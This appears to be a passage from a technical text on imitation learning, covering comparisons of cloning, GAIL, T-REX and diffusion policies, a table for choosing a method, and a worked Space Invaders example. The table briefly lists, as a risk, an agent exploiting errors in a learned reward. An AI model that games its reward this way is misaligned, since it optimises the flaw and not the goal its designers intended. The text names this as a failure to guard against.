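*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) compared cloning, GAIL, AIRL and T-REX on five simulated control tasks, using the same 100 demonstrations per task for each method. GAIL had the highest return of the four on three tasks, though only narrowly on one of them. T-REX had the highest return on Hopper, and cloning had the highest on Walker. When trained on human demonstrations of a lunar landing game, all four did worse than the demonstrators.

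The input to the reward network mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing T-REX's raw measurements with a few hand-chosen features raised its return in Hopper from 1,335 to 2,657. In the landing game with demonstrations from a trained agent, the return rose from −171 to 195. Shah and colleagues used only three seeds and little tuning, and none of the tasks had image inputs.

Houssaini and colleagues did use images, but they compared only two kinds of cloning, ACT and a diffusion policy. They tested 16 combinations of task and robot hand or gripper, most with 50 human demonstrations. ACT had the higher success rate in nine and the diffusion policy in three. In the other four, neither succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. Differences of a few points mean little because each success rate has a standard error of about four points.

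They also trained the diffusion policy on exact object positions. It succeeded less often with images in 13 of the 16 combinations. For example, its success rate at placing a mug on a rack was 82% with exact positions and 56% with images. Rankings of methods based on numerical inputs may therefore not hold for images.

None of these studies compares cloning, discriminators, clip comparisons and ranked demonstrations on the same images, so published scores are a poor basis for choosing between these approaches. It makes more sense to start from the available data.

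### Choosing a method

| Available data | Can the agent practise? | Human time after recording | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations with actions | No | None | Cloning with augmentation | Mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations |
| Good demonstrations with actions | Yes | None | Cloning, then IQ-Learn or ROT | The agent does not surpass the demonstrator |
| Good video without actions | Yes | None | Rewards from checkpoints or video prediction | The reward fits only familiar screens |
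| Video of clearly varying quality | Yes | An hour or two of ranking | T-REX | The agent exploits errors in the reward |
| Mediocre demonstrations with actions, all of similar quality | Yes | None | D-REX | The reward includes the demonstrator's habits |
| A large fixed dataset of varying quality, with actions | No | An hour or two of ranking | T-REX's reward with offline learning | The reward is wrong about unfamiliar behaviour |
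| No recordings | Yes | Five to nine hours of labelling | Clip comparisons | The agent never does anything worth preferring |
| Demonstrations with actions, in a task that is hard to explore | Yes | Several hours of labelling | Comparisons with demonstrations | A weak demonstrator holds the agent back |
| A written description of the goal | Yes | Little | Labels from a vision-language model | Many labels are wrong |

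The times are rough estimates for tasks like Atari games. Cloning is worth trying first whenever recorded actions are available, because it takes little compute and provides a baseline for the other methods. If the clone fails, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking the data coverage, history length and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself.

The table also assumes that the demonstrator and the agent have similar bodies and viewpoints. For agents that move differently from the demonstrator, *Learning from Observation* describes methods that match how often each situation occurs instead of matching the changes from frame to frame.

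As a worked example, suppose a group wants to train an agent on a game like Space Invaders without using the score. The group has an emulator, five hours of one person's time and 20 three-minute videos of amateurs playing, whose skill clearly varies. The videos do not include the players' actions.

The group's videos don't include actions, so it cannot use ordinary cloning, IQ-Learn or D-REX. Checkpoints don't suit the game well because the same screens rarely recur. The videos vary in quality, so T-REX is the natural first choice.

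Watching the videos takes an hour. The person can then rank them by inserting one at a time into the ranking, starting each search in the middle. This takes at most 69 comparisons, while judging every pair would take 190. At a minute per comparison, watching and ranking take a little over two hours. The remaining time allows about 2,100 clip comparisons, which the group uses to correct the reward while the agent trains.

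Two other agents serve as baselines. One receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives. The other learns only from clip comparisons, using 3,750 labels, which also take five hours. All three agents use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and amount of practice, with three seeds each.

The group cannot use the score to choose between methods, so people watch pairs of games without knowing which agent played which. If they compare two methods on 50 pairs spread across all the seeds, the standard error of the preference rate is about seven percentage points. A preference for one method in 70% of the pairs would be good evidence that it plays better, but 55% could easily be chance.
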